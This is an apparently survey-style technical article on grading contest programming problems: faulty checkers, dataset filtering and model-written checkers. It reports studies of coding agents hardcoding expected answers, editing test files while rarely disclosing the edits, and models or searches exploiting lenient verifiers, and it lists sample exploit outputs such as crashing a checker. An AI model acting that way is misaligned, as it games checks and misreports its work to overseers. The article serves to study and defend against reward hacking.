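Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more willing to hardcode the answer a test expects when that answer is correct but different from their own than when it is wrong. GPT-5 cheated on 44% of the ambiguous problems in EvilGenie, and Claude Sonnet 4 on 33%. On the LiveCodeBench problems in ImpossibleBench, where the tests are deliberately wrong, the rates were about 0% and 5%. EvilGenie has only nine ambiguous problems, so each one changes an agent's rate by 11 points.

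Training on problems like arc191_c could make hardcoding more common. If one program in a group of eight hardcodes the stored answers and four others solve the problem correctly, exact match gives the hardcoded program an advantage of +2.65 and each correct one −0.38. Neither EvilGenie nor ImpossibleBench trained models, so this is a prediction from the advantage formula.

Hidden tests would prevent some of this hardcoding. Of the nine hardcoded programs for ambiguous problems in EvilGenie, three passed both the visible and hidden tests, five passed only the visible tests, and one failed some of the visible tests. Grading with the hidden tests would take the reward away from the five, but the programs without hardcoding would still fail.

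### A catalogue of nine defects

Gomez used the same nine problems to test whether agents would report a broken grader if they had a way to do so. The catalogue of defects shows that six of the nine reject valid alternatives:

| Problem | Defect | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| abc396_e | Accepts one of several sequences with the smallest sum | Rejected alternatives |
| arc185_c | Accepts one of several valid triples | Rejected alternatives |
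| arc188_c | Accepts one of several valid sets | Rejected alternatives |
| arc190_a | Accepts one construction, which is not optimal | Rejected alternatives and bad data |
| arc191_c | Accepts one of several valid pairs, and a visible test has a fault | Rejected alternatives and bad data |
| arc195_c | Accepts one of several valid placements, rejects some valid "No" answers and misreads some output | Rejected alternatives and a parsing error |
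| abc392_f | Has two malformed tests | Bad data |
| abc397_d | Stores a wrong answer | Bad data |
| abc385_f | Has a flaw in the test code that never changed a verdict | No practical effect |

To find out which programs were correct, Gomez had Claude Fable 5 write a new judging program for each problem from its statement alone. A second model, GLM-5.2, did the same independently, and their judging rules never conflicted. In the first comparison, 388 of 1,800 runs ended with a correct program that the original grader had rejected.

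Nearly half of these, 183, came from abc397_d, which asks for two positive integers. For the input 27, the stored jury answer is `3 0`, but 0 is not positive and the right answer is −1. A special checker that relied on the jury answer could make the same mistake.

Without any countermeasure, agents cheated in only one of 40 runs on abc397_d, compared with 31 of 40 on arc191_c. The wrong answer in abc397_d was in a hidden test, so the agents saw no failure to work around. On arc191_c, they could see the tests rejecting correct pairs.

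### Cheating, repairing and reporting

Gomez ran eight models from five developers five times on each problem under several conditions, with 360 runs per condition. One condition added a policy that forbade editing the tests and hardcoding. Another added a tool for reporting problems to a human reviewer, and a third added both the policy and the tool. A fourth added a short instruction against reward hacking to the prompt.

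Gomez counted a run as reward hacking if the agent hardcoded an answer or edited a test file. This definition looks at the act, so it includes agents that edited an overly strict test and also wrote a correct program. Gabor and colleagues note that such a repair could even be desirable. The last column leaves out test edits that came with a correct program:

| Condition | Hacking runs | Rate | Rate without those edits |
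|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither measure | 85 | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Short instruction | 61 | 16.9% | 7.8% |
| Reporting tool | 54 | 15.0% | 10.6% |
| Policy | 35 | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Policy and reporting tool | 19 | 5.3% | 3.6% |

The policy and tool together reduce hacking by more than three-quarters under either definition. Among the weaker measures, the reporting tool alone does slightly better than the short instruction when every edit counts as hacking, but worse when correct programs are excused.

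The agents' behavior was not entirely excusable, because they rarely disclosed that they had edited the test files. Across the four conditions other than the short instruction, they edited test files in 95 runs and mentioned the edit in only three of their submitted answers. In ten of the 95 runs, the edit made an incorrect program pass.

Hacking was close to zero on Gomez's nine control problems, which had sound grading. This suggests that the defects caused most of the cheating. The 23.6% rate is not typical of AI models, because Gomez screened 14 models and continued with only the eight that had cheated in at least 8% of runs. Including the other six would lower the rate to about 15%.

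The small number of problems limits what the study can show about other defects. Runs on the same problem tend to turn out alike, so Gomez estimates that the 360 runs carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. The combined measures still clearly reduced hacking in an analysis that allowed for this similarity, but the size of the effect was very uncertain. The odds of hacking were 5.6 times as high without the measures (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 14.6).

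The effect also varied between models. With both measures in place, six of the eight never cheated, and two Gemini models accounted for all 19 remaining cases. Part of the benefit may have come from the wording of the prompt, which told agents that reporting a problem is always better than gaming the tests.

Reporting did not noticeably reduce the number of problems solved. Agents solved 50.6% of the problems without the measures and 52.5% with both, according to the new judging programs. They filed 154 reports, and 153 of them named the actual defect.

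Some reports also explained how to fix the grading. In a report on arc191_c, Claude Fable 5 recommended a special judge and described a correct one. The judge first tests whether A^N − 1 is a multiple of M. Then, for every prime p that divides N, it tests that A^(N/p) − 1 is not a multiple of M. For N = 6, it would check that A^6 − 1 is a multiple of M and that A^3 − 1 and A^2 − 1 are not, which also rules out A − 1. This takes milliseconds and accepts every valid pair.

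## Can a dataset do without checkers?

Contest sites rarely publish their checkers, and writing thousands by hand would take far too long. Dataset builders have therefore tried several substitutes, most of which use solutions already known to be correct. Each either leaves some false rejections or changes which problems the dataset contains.

### Voting on the right answer

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, which introduced the CodeContests dataset in 2022, used human solutions to detect multi-answer problems. It flagged a problem if, on any one test, correct solutions printed at least five different outputs, or if two different outputs each came from more than one solution. About a quarter of the validation problems were flagged.

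The thresholds stop a single faulty program from triggering the flag, but they can miss problems that nearly everyone solves the same way. If 99 solutions to a task-ordering test use a queue and one uses a stack, at most one output would differ from the rest, so the problem would appear to have only one answer.

Flagging a problem didn't give it a checker. The researchers still graded it against one output, the one that most human solutions printed, and they acknowledged that this could underestimate their model. Choosing the most common output separately for each test can even produce a set of answers that no correct program matches. Take the two ordering inputs from earlier. Input A has four tasks, with 1 before 3, 2 before 3 and 2 before 4, and input B has three tasks, with 2 before 1. The shares here are invented:

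| Method | Share of correct solutions | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Queue | 30% | `1 2 3 4` | `2 3 1` |
| Lowest number first | 30% | `1 2 3 4` | `2 1 3` |
| Stack | 20% | `2 4 1 3` | `3 2 1` |
| Depth-first search | 20% | `2 4 1 3` | `3 2 1` |
| Most common output | | `1 2 3 4` | `3 2 1` |

All four methods are correct, and all four fail one of the two tests.

*Magistral* (2025), a report on two reasoning models, describes a similar vote. The developers ran the available solutions on every test and discarded tests with too little agreement. If the solutions agreed well enough but none matched the stored output, the developers replaced it with the most common output. This is a sensible way to repair a wrong stored output when only one answer is correct, but on a problem with several valid outputs, it may only replace one valid output with a more common one.

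CodeContests also considered accepting any output that some human solution had printed. This reduced false rejections but significantly increased false acceptances, probably because some solutions labelled correct are wrong on some tests, and each of these adds a wrong output to the accepted list. A validation problem has about 255 solutions labelled correct on average. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong on a given test, independently of the others, the list for that test has a 92% chance of containing a wrong output. On a yes-or-no test, one wrong program makes both answers acceptable. Models also tend to make the same mistakes as people, such as using a number type that is too small, so their wrong outputs are often on the list.

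Pooling outputs doesn't eliminate false rejections either, because 255 programs can print at most 255 different outputs for a test, which may have far more valid ones.

### Dropping the problems

A simpler option is to leave out problems with multiple valid outputs. For its 500 Codeforces problems, *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* first excluded every problem that needs a special judge, then checked that ten correct solutions to each remaining problem always printed identical outputs. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025), another study of test generation, removed 42 special-judge problems, including interactive ones.

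Some of the excluded problems would be easy to check. The first study's example is Kevin and Geometry, which gives a list of stick lengths and asks for any four that form an isosceles trapezoid, or −1 if there are none. A checker would have to confirm that the four sticks are in the list, that two have equal length c, and that the other two differ by less than 2c. It would need the jury's answer only when a submission outputs −1.

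Among reports on training data, *AceReason-Nemotron* is the most explicit about exclusion. It removed multi-solution and interactive problems to limit false rejections, and 8,520 problems remained after all its filters. *PaCoRe* (2026) either had a language model write the checker or skipped the problem. Wang and colleagues removed interactive problems but kept multi-answer ones and gave them checkers. *CodeContests-O* (2026) also excludes interactive problems but doesn't list multi-answer ones among its exclusions.

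Other training reports describe only a comparison with the stored output. *CWM* (2025), which used 81,000 coding prompts for reinforcement learning, counts a solution as correct only if it produces the expected output on every test. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) states that all correct submissions yield identical outputs, but this is often untrue for the CodeContests problems it trains on, which number about 12,200.

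Developers can also drop multi-answer problems without meaning to. *AceReason-Nemotron* excludes problems that DeepSeek-R1 failed in all eight attempts. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) likewise excludes problems on which every sample fails, to remove flawed or excessively hard ones. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 80% of the time, but exact match accepts only one in 20 of its correct programs. Each attempt then has a 4% chance of passing, and all eight fail 72% of the time, so the filter would usually discard an easy problem.

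*Rufus-Air* (2026) also compares outputs but keeps problems with no passing sample, because later attempts may succeed. If such a problem has many valid answers, the comparison continues to penalise correct programs during training.

### Keeping only the tests on which solutions agree

Builders can also keep a problem and remove individual tests. In *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write programs that generate 80 ordinary inputs and 20 edge cases for each problem. They ran two reference solutions on every input and kept the input only if both printed the same output. If the solutions disagreed, the model was told so and revised its generator, for up to three rounds. The finished dataset has 27,965 problems with an average of 86 tests each.

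This filter catches many invalid inputs, but two correct programs can disagree on a valid input that has several correct answers. Fu and colleagues recognise this and also have a language model write checkers for such problems. Without those checkers, the filter would leave two kinds of input.

The first kind has only one valid answer. If one reference solution for the ordering problem uses a queue and the other a stack, the filter removes both A and B. It keeps a chain such as "1 before 2, 2 before 3, 3 before 4", which has one valid order. An input has a single valid order only if a rule directly links each task to the next one in that order. Of all possible sets of rules that don't contradict each other, 35% allow only one order for four tasks, 6% for ten and 0.3% for twenty.

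Tests made only of such chains are weak because they can miss wrong programs. For example, a program might start at a task with no predecessors, follow the rules from task to task, and print each task when it reaches it. Its output is right on every chain. On input A, however, it goes from 1 to 3 before it reaches 2 and prints `1 3 2 4`, which breaks the rule that 2 comes before 3. Input A would have caught the error, but the filter removed that test.

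The second kind has several valid answers, but both references break ties the same way. If one reference uses a queue and the other takes the lowest number first, both print `1 2 3 4` for A, so the filter keeps it. Exact match then rejects a correct program that uses a stack and prints `2 4 1 3`. The feedback to the generator can make both problems worse by steering the model away from inputs that expose differences between correct programs.

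More references remove more of these inputs. Suppose correct solutions print one of two valid outputs, and the builders choose references at random. The table shows how often all the references agree, so that the input survives:

| Share printing the more common output | 2 references | 10 references | 30 references |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50% | 0.2% | Practically never |
| 95% | 90.5% | 60% | 21% |
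| 99% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

*Klear-CodeTest* uses two reference solutions, the 500-problem Codeforces benchmark uses ten, and CodeContests used 30 for its generated tests. Even 30 references will usually agree on an input if only one correct solution in 100 gives a different output. Adding references also removes more of the inputs that have several valid answers, so the remaining tests are more likely to be the weak ones with only one valid answer.

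If a problem comes with a checker, comparing verdicts instead of outputs avoids this trade-off, because two solutions can print different valid outputs and both pass. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a set of 22,000 problems, each packaged with its tests and auxiliary files. The developers kept a problem only if its grading gave consistent verdicts across reference and generated solutions.

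### Using the official judge

Researchers can submit programs to the contest site, which already has a checker. For CodeElo, Quan and colleagues built a bot that submits each program to Codeforces and reads the verdict. This gives them the site's hidden tests, checkers and interactors, and the same machines that human contestants use. They describe the method as having zero false positives, but that holds only as far as the site's tests are complete.

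Submitting programs to the contest site is too slow and intrusive for training. CodeElo has 387 problems and allows eight attempts at each, so testing one model may take 3,096 submissions, and testing all 33 models in the study may take up to about 102,000. Quan and colleagues chose the limit of eight partly to avoid flooding the site, and they note that it may lower the models' ratings slightly. One pass of reinforcement learning over the 26,000 problems that Zheng and colleagues used, with eight programs per problem, would require 208,000 submissions.

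Researchers also need the site's permission. Quan and colleagues say they followed Codeforces' terms. They restrict the method to limited academic use outside live contests, where the site limits AI use. They held back their submission code until they could assess the risks and ask Codeforces for permission, and advised others to write their own in the meantime.

Nobody outside Codeforces can rerun the grading independently, because the hidden tests and checkers stay on the site. If the site adds tests, replaces its machines or blocks the bot, a new model's score may not be comparable with earlier scores.

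*VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of 1,006 LeetCode and Codeforces problems, uses the official judges only to confirm that its reference programs are correct. It then runs models' code offline on stored pairs of inputs and outputs. This takes far fewer submissions, but an accepted reference program doesn't help the grader decide whether a different output is also valid.

### Rewriting the problem so that one answer is right

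A builder can also add a rule to the problem statement that leaves only one correct output. The usual rule is to print the lexicographically smallest output, the one with the smallest first number, with ties broken by the second number, and so on. Exact match then works if the reference solution follows the rule.

For the ordering problem, the added difficulty is small. At each step the program must take the lowest-numbered available task, so it needs a priority queue, which quickly finds the smallest item, instead of an ordinary queue. With 200,000 tasks, each priority queue operation takes around 17 steps, which is still fast. But programs that use a stack are now wrong, so their old verdicts no longer apply. The builder has to recompute every jury answer and find new correct programs to test the grader with.

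On other problems, the same rule removes the trick that made the problem solvable. For example, arc191_c asks for A and M such that N is the smallest positive n for which Aⁿ − 1 is a multiple of M. For N = 101, the simple solution, A = N + 1 and M = N², gives A = 102 and M = 10,201.

Now suppose the statement asks for the smallest A, and then the smallest M. A = 1 never works when N is above 1, but A = 2 always works with M = 2ᴺ − 1, so the program must find the smallest suitable M among the divisors of 2ᴺ − 1. When N is prime, this is the smallest prime factor of 2ᴺ − 1. For N = 101, the program has to factor a 31-digit number to find the answer, 7,432,339,208,719, whereas the original problem took one line of arithmetic.

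A tie-break rule can also make a problem easier by hinting at the method. "Lexicographically smallest" suggests building the output one item at a time, each time choosing the smallest item that still allows a valid output. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), which tests models on rewritten problems, treats the tie-break rule as part of the task. Its grading prompt includes a check that the rewrite keeps the same rule for every possible input, and the researchers accept a draft only if it gets full marks for faithfulness. By that standard, a canonical rewrite is a new problem, and the original's difficulty rating no longer applies to it.

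### What the remaining problems teach and test

Dropping a multi-answer problem is safer than training on it with exact match, but dropping all of them changes which skills a dataset covers. The remaining problems mostly ask for a number, a yes or no, or a unique object. A model can still get a reward for computing the weight of the heaviest path, but not for printing the path. It also gets little practice at inventing a construction like A = N + 1 and M = N², where the hard part is finding, among many valid answers, one that is easy to build.

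Codeforces tags many problems with multiple valid outputs as "constructive algorithms". CodeElo tested two models from 2024 with one attempt per problem. o1-mini solved 22.2% of the problems with this tag and 26.9% of all problems, while QwQ-32B-Preview solved 15.4% of the tagged problems and 18.6% of all problems. The gap suggests that a benchmark without these problems would have made both models look slightly better than they were. However, the tag only roughly identifies problems with multiple valid outputs, because some constructive problems have a single answer and most problems carry several tags.

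## How do checkers come to accept wrong answers?

When a checker accepts wrong answers, it is often because its author left out a check, so none of the existing lines look wrong. The checker still accepts every correct output and rejects most incorrect ones.

### The common faults

Most examples here use the same problem: write 10 as the sum of three positive whole numbers that are all even or all odd, or print NO if that is impossible. One correct output is YES followed by `4 2 4`. The table leaves out YES.

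| Fault | Wrong output that passes | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing constraint | `5 2 3` | It mixes odd and even numbers |
| Unchecked range | `-2 6 6` | −2 is not positive |
| Unchecked length | `10` | It has one number instead of three |
| Permitted duplicates | `2 2 3 4`, for the four-task ordering problem | It lists task 2 twice and omits task 1 |
| Trust in a printed value | `8: 1 4`, for the heaviest path | The path weighs only 4 |
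| Unchallenged NO | `NO` | An answer exists |
| Ignored trailing output | `4 2 4 7` | It has an extra number |
| Checker failure counted as a pass | `-42 2 3 4`, for the ordering problem | −42 is not a task, and looking up its position may crash the checker |

Comparisons that let NaN through belong on the same list.

The ordering checker accepts `2 2 3 4`, despite the duplicate, if it doesn't test whether a task already has a position. Task 1 is missing from the output, so it keeps its initial position of 0, which is before all the others, and the rule "1 before 3" appears to be satisfied.

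Length faults are dangerous because an empty list passes any test that checks items one by one. Some problems ask the program to print the length k and then the k items. Zlobober points out that a loop meant to read k numbers reads nothing when k = −5, just as when k = 0.

Even teaching examples contain this kind of fault. Piskoviste's *Batch checker*, a manual page for problem setters, gives a sample checker for the task of printing N positive integers that sum to K. A comment in the code warns the reader to check all constraints, but the code never counts the numbers. For N = 3 and K = 10, a program that prints `10` gets full marks. The checker also gives half marks for any other sum of at least K/2, so `1000` gets half marks.

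A checker can also test the wrong file. testlib passes the participant's output before the jury answer, while the first judge type on Piskoviste's page passes the jury answer first. If someone moves a checker from one system to the other without changing the order, it may verify the jury answer every time and accept every program. The file names in ScaleBox make the same mistake easy, because `stdout.txt` holds the reference output and `answer.txt` holds the participant's.

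Checkers written by language models are often too lenient. Zheng and colleagues tested such checkers on 27 hard problems, using human-written checkers as the standard. The generated checkers accepted between 11.5% and 15.8% of incorrect submissions, depending on the model. When Fu and colleagues had a model review and repair generated checkers, the repairs mostly made the validity checks stricter and the tolerances more reasonable.

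### The equal-parity problem in full

The small problem is one case of Codeforces' *B. Same Parity Summands*. Each test input has up to 1,000 cases, and each case gives two positive integers, n up to 10⁹ and k up to 100. For each case, the program must print YES followed by k positive integers that add up to n and are all even or all odd, or NO if no such integers exist. Any valid list is acceptable, and YES and NO may use any capitalization.

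Zheng and colleagues appear to use this problem in a figure that contrasts exact match with a special judge. The checker sketched there compares only the sums. The figure is schematic, so it doesn't show that ScaleBox's real checkers have this fault, but a real checker written that way would make these mistakes for n = 10 and k = 3:

| Output after YES | Exact match with `4 2 4` | Sum only | Complete checker |
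|---|---|---|---|
| `4 2 4` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| `2 2 6` | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| `5 2 3` | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| `10` | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

The output `2 2 6` is valid because its three numbers are positive and even and add up to 10. The numbers in `5 2 3` also add up to 10, but that output is invalid because 5 and 3 are odd.

Testing the count and the sign as well would not be enough. Of the 36 ordered lists of three positive integers that add up to 10, only six are valid. All six consist of even numbers, because three odd numbers have an odd sum. A checker that omitted only the parity condition would therefore accept 30 wrong lists.

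Here is a complete checker:

```
read t from the input
repeat t times:
    read n and k from the input
    possible = (n >= k and n - k is even)
               or (n >= 2k and n is even)

    word = next word in the output, in capitals
    if there is no such word: PRESENTATION ERROR
    if word is NO:
        if possible: WRONG ANSWER
        go to the next case
    if word is not YES: WRONG ANSWER

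    total = 0, stored in 64 bits
    for i = 1 to k:
        a = next integer in the output
        if there is no such integer: PRESENTATION ERROR
        if a < 1 or a > n: WRONG ANSWER
        if i = 1: parity = a mod 2
        if a mod 2 is not parity: WRONG ANSWER
        total = total + a
    if total is not n: WRONG ANSWER

if anything is left in the output: PRESENTATION ERROR
OK
```

The `possible` line lets the checker judge a NO without the jury answer. The sum of k positive odd numbers is at least k and differs from k by an even number, and any n that meets both conditions can be written as k − 1 ones plus one other odd number. The sum of k positive even numbers is even and at least 2k, and any such n can be written as k − 1 twos plus one other even number. The checker needs no similar test for a false YES, because when no valid list exists, any list the program prints will fail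 the loop.

The checker needs a 64-bit total because a 32-bit one can overflow. For n = 1,000,000,000 and k = 8, a program could print 661,870,912 eight times. Each number is positive, even and no larger than n, but the sum is 5,294,967,296. A 32-bit total would normally wrap round to exactly 1,000,000,000, so the checker would accept the output even though it tests every condition in the statement.

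### Why a rare fault matters more in training

A contest can tolerate a checker fault that one program in 10,000 would trigger, because contestants submit a limited number of programs and rarely see the checker's code, and a wrong program that is accepted affects only one person's result. One training pass over 26,000 problems, with eight programs for each, would include about 20 programs that trigger the fault, and training would reward them.

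Suppose that 0.1% of a model's programs for some problem exploit a fault in the checker, and that each training update doubles the odds of accepted programs relative to rejected ones. If the accepted share starts at a, then after t updates it is

2ᵗa / (1 − a + 2ᵗa)

The table compares a problem the model can't solve with one for which 0.4% of its programs are correct:

| Updates | Unsolved problem: exploits | Solvable problem: exploits | Solvable problem: correct |
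|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 16.7% | 67.0% |
| 15 | 97.0% | 19.9% | 79.5% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 20.0% | 80.0% |

On the unsolved problem, exploits come to dominate the model's outputs. On the solvable one, they level off at 20%, because one in five accepted programs was an exploit from the start and doubling both exploits and correct programs preserves that ratio. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, call this behaviour a filter because training raises the share of accepted outputs without changing the mix among them. A checker's faults therefore do the most harm on problems that the model rarely solves.

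Training can't reinforce an exploit until the model first produces it by chance. If 0.1% of the model's programs use the exploit, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain one that does. But when such a program is the only one accepted in its group, it gets the largest advantage possible for a group of that size.

Real training differs from the filter because a model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an exploit that works on one problem becomes more likely on others too. If the checkers for those problems reject the exploit, training makes it less likely again.

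Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 64 multiplication questions, using a verifier that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. Before training, the wrong answers had on average 12.8% of the probability that the model gave to accepted answers. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each question had its own wrong answer. When all 64 questions shared one wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0%, and the model's true accuracy was 84.0% instead of 97.4%.

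The verifier had the same number of faults in both cases. The rise to 16.0% is uncertain because the ten runs ended between 2% and 56%. But when the learning rate was three times as high, the shared wrong answer rose in all ten runs, by about 60 points on average.

A fault in shared code should be more dangerous than a fault in one problem's checker. If one checker doesn't check parity, a model can exploit that only on that problem. But if the judge counts every checker crash as a pass, or every checker comes from a template that accepts NO without verifying it, a model may earn rewards across the dataset with the same exploit.

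### Accidental acceptance and learned exploitation

A checker may accept a wrong answer by accident, when a program written to solve the problem contains an error that the checker doesn't detect. A model has learned to exploit the checker if training makes such programs more common because they are rewarded. To distinguish the two cases, developers can measure what share of accepted programs are wrong before training and see whether that share grows.

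Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models on short Python tasks with weak tests. One group was trained with the original tests, about three per task, and another with about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the larger set. An audit confirmed that 47.57% of these programs were wrong, so even the stricter tests were an unreliable guide to correctness.

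The share of false acceptances was already at its long-run level in the first training steps and did not grow over 400 steps. Untrained models also printed the same wrong outputs. On held-out tasks, the models trained with the larger test set scored only 0.2 points higher. Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the models already made and did not teach them to exploit the tests. The main experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and wrong answers were accepted because tests were missing, so a larger model facing a lenient checker might behave differently.

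Nobody appears to have documented a language model learning to exploit a faulty output checker during reinforcement learning on contest problems. The closest evidence comes from other settings.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes the closest match to a missing constraint. It studied puzzles where a model must find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", but the verifier checked only whether the answer labelled the given trains correctly. In controlled training, models learned to list each train's label instead of stating a rule. A stricter verifier, which required the answer to also work on an equivalent puzzle, eliminated the shortcut.

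Mathematical constructions are closer to the outputs that contest checkers judge. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, which searches for high-scoring programs by improving a pool of them, found loopholes in its scoring code. Some arose where the code checked a condition, such as positivity, only at selected points, so a function that dips below zero between those points would pass. AlphaEvolve found these loopholes through search, so they don't show what a model would learn from a lenient checker in training.

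In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned during reinforcement learning to exploit a flaw in a language model's judgement rather than in a program's logic. It put increasingly complex code into its actions until the model judging them accepted wrong results.

Some contest programs contain attempts to cheat, but these target the test data and seldom succeed. *X-Coder* reports a review of 700 programs from its trained model, 60 of which contained a hacking pattern, mostly hardcoded sample answers. Of those 60, 59 failed all the hidden tests, and the other also contained a correct general algorithm. This is mildly reassuring about weak tests but is little evidence about lenient checkers, because a program that always prints NO can exploit a lenient checker without any knowledge of the tests.

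### Complete conditions and fail-closed verdicts

The basic defence is a complete predicate, a test that passes exactly when the output meets every condition in the statement. Setters can go through the statement sentence by sentence and, for each condition, write one output that breaks only that condition. For the equal-parity problem, `5 2 3`, `-2 6 6` and `10` would each expose a different gap. Kattis' *Changelog* (2025) lists support in the contest package format for invalid test data that validators must reject. Automated attacks, such as the fuzzing in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), can search for gaps that the setters missed.

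A judge should also fail closed, accepting an output only when the checker explicitly accepts it. Kattis requires exit code 42 for a correct output and 43 for an incorrect one. Any other code, including 0, means that the checker failed, and the judging system must notify the contest staff. These unusual codes keep verdicts distinct from ordinary crashes. An unhandled error in a Java or Python program produces exit code 1, so a judge that treats 1 as "wrong answer" can't distinguish a broken checker from a wrong program. ScaleBox's generated checkers use 0 and 1, so a program can't get accepted by crashing the checker, but a crash can cause a false rejection that goes unnoticed.

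A judge must also not count a test as passed when the checker times out. Without a time limit, one enormous output could stall a training run. Kattis lists 60 seconds and 2,048 MiB of memory as typical limits for a checker.

When a checker crashes during training, the program that triggered the crash should get no reward, and someone should inspect the test. Leaving the test out of the grade would create another exploit, because a program could print `-42` on every test it can't solve, crash the checker each time, and be graded only on the others.

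### Keeping the checker out of reach

Even a correct checker can accept wrong answers if the submitted program can change it or read the jury answer. *SimHack* (2026) deliberately built this weakness into a training environment. The prompt gives the name of the function that will evaluate the solution, `run_tests()`, but not its code. If the model writes its own `run_tests()`, the grading code runs that version, so the model can earn full reward by writing one that reports success.

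The judge can prevent this by running the submitted program and the checker separately. The submitted program runs in a sandbox that contains only the test input, and the judge saves what it prints. After it stops, the checker starts in a different environment with the input, the saved output and the jury answer. The checker must treat the saved output as data and never execute any of it.

Fu and colleagues' sandbox blocks network access, runs submissions without administrator rights, allows only a fixed list of system calls and makes most of the file system read-only. Read-only access stops a submission from changing the jury's answer file but not from copying it, so that file should not be in the sandbox.

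Agents that repair software need more isolation because they work inside a whole project. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) graded each submitted patch in a separate environment so that changes to the agent's workspace could not directly carry over to the verifier. It also removed later commits from the project's history because they could contain the reference solution.

### Auditing the outputs that pass

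A checker can't be wrong to accept an output identical to a correct jury answer, so an audit only has to cover the accepted outputs that differ from the jury's. This saves a lot of reading on problems where most programs print the same output.

Rarer faults take larger random samples to find. If 1% of the differing outputs are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. At 0.1%, the same chance requires about 3,000. But an exploit that training rewards will become more common, so repeating a small audit during training can catch what the first one missed.

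Auditors should look first for wrong outputs that recur across problems. Li and colleagues compared two patches that removed the same number of verifier errors, but the resulting models differed by up to 38 points in true accuracy. Fixing mistakes a model repeats across many questions matters more than lowering the error count. In a contest dataset, an auditor might start with programs that print NO for every case, print almost nothing, or print far more than the jury does.

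An audit can begin before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the larger set. The count predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. For a multi-answer problem, a second, independently written checker could replace the larger test set.

High scores deserve particular suspicion because they can come from weak tests or a scoring defect. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), mathematicians who inspected AlphaEvolve's results could detect when a perfect score had one of these causes. Beam's developers automated part of this work by having a language model examine each passing submission, and they gave zero reward to any it classified as a successful hack.

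Audit results can also correct the training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a language model whose reward rose while its correctness fell. The researchers reversed this trend by using correctness labels from audits of some responses to adjust the training updates.

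## How do language models write checkers?

Most systems that generate checkers follow the same four steps. A language model reads the problem statement and decides whether the problem needs a checker. It then chooses a ready-made checker or writes a new one. The system tests the checker, and the model repairs or rewrites it if it fails. The systems differ most in how they test, and the choice of tests largely determines which faults remain.

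### Deciding whether a problem needs a checker

He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, warn the model in their prompt that a problem may allow several answers even if its statement doesn't mention this, and show it a correct program. They used GPT-4o to build HardTests, a dataset of 26,600 problems, 25.4% of which needed a custom checker. Not all of these are multi-answer problems. The default comparison ignores only whitespace at the ends of lines and of the whole output, so even an unordered list needs custom code.

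If the model wrongly decides that a problem doesn't need a special checker, later steps rarely correct the mistake. For example, if it overlooks the alternative orders in the task-ordering problem, CodeContests+ gives the problem a built-in checker such as ncmp, which rejects every valid order except the jury's.

The Open-R1 project relied on human solutions instead, as CodeContests had, for its dataset of more than 10,000 Codeforces problems. The project ran correct solutions and looked for outputs that differed from the stored answer, which can reveal other valid outputs not mentioned in the problem statement. But Codeforces cuts off long tests after about 400 characters, so the project had complete official data only for small tests, which tend to have fewer valid outputs.

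### Writing the code

Most systems give the model a template, so it writes only the part that judges the output. Zheng and colleagues include an example problem with its checker, plus code that reads the three files and sets the exit code. Fu and colleagues provide a Python script with one empty function, `is_valid_output`.

A template can have faults of its own. The script in Klear-CodeTest receives the input, the output and the jury answer as command-line arguments. Linux normally limits a single argument to 128 KiB, but an ordering of 200,000 tasks takes about 1.3 MB. A system that ran the script this way could not start the checker on the largest tests.

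Instructions about the jury answer also vary. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model use it to save computation. Of the two examples given by He and colleagues, one needs the jury answer to judge a NO and the other needs only the input. *Solvita* forbids reading the jury answer. It allows slow brute force because its checkers run on small data, but it also tells the model not to reject large valid inputs just because brute force would be slow. For a problem like the heaviest path, the model may be unable to follow both instructions.

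Wang and colleagues include one complete model-written checker, for Codeforces problem 152E. The input is a garden divided into squares, with the number of flowers in each. The program must cover some squares with concrete so that the concrete connects certain important squares and kills as few flowers as possible. It prints the number of flowers killed and a plan of the garden, with an X on each concrete square.

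The checker makes all the necessary tests but makes them in the wrong order. It adds up the flowers under the concrete, compares the sum with the printed number, and then compares it with the jury's. If the sum is lower than the jury's, it returns Fail at once, before testing whether the plan connects anything. Take a garden of three squares in a row, with 1, 2 and 3 flowers, where both end squares are important:

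| Output | Right verdict | This checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `6`, then `XXX` | OK | OK |
| `4`, then `X.X` | Wrong answer | Fail |
| `0`, then `...` | Wrong answer | Fail |

The mistake is harmless if a Fail verdict earns no reward. But if a training system accepts answers that seem to beat the jury's, a program can earn full reward by printing 0 and an empty plan on every test.

### What the sample output can test

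Wang and colleagues test each new checker on the sample from the problem statement. They supply the sample output twice, as the participant's output and as the jury answer. If the checker rejects it, the model gets the sample and the checker's message and tries again.

This catches crashes and misunderstandings of the format, but it can't catch a checker that merely compares text, because the two files are identical. Here are four possible checkers for the four-task ordering problem, where the sample output is `1 2 3 4`:

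| Checker | Sample output in both files | Another valid order, `2 4 1 3` |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every rule | Accepts | Accepts |
| Compares the text with the jury answer | Accepts | Rejects |
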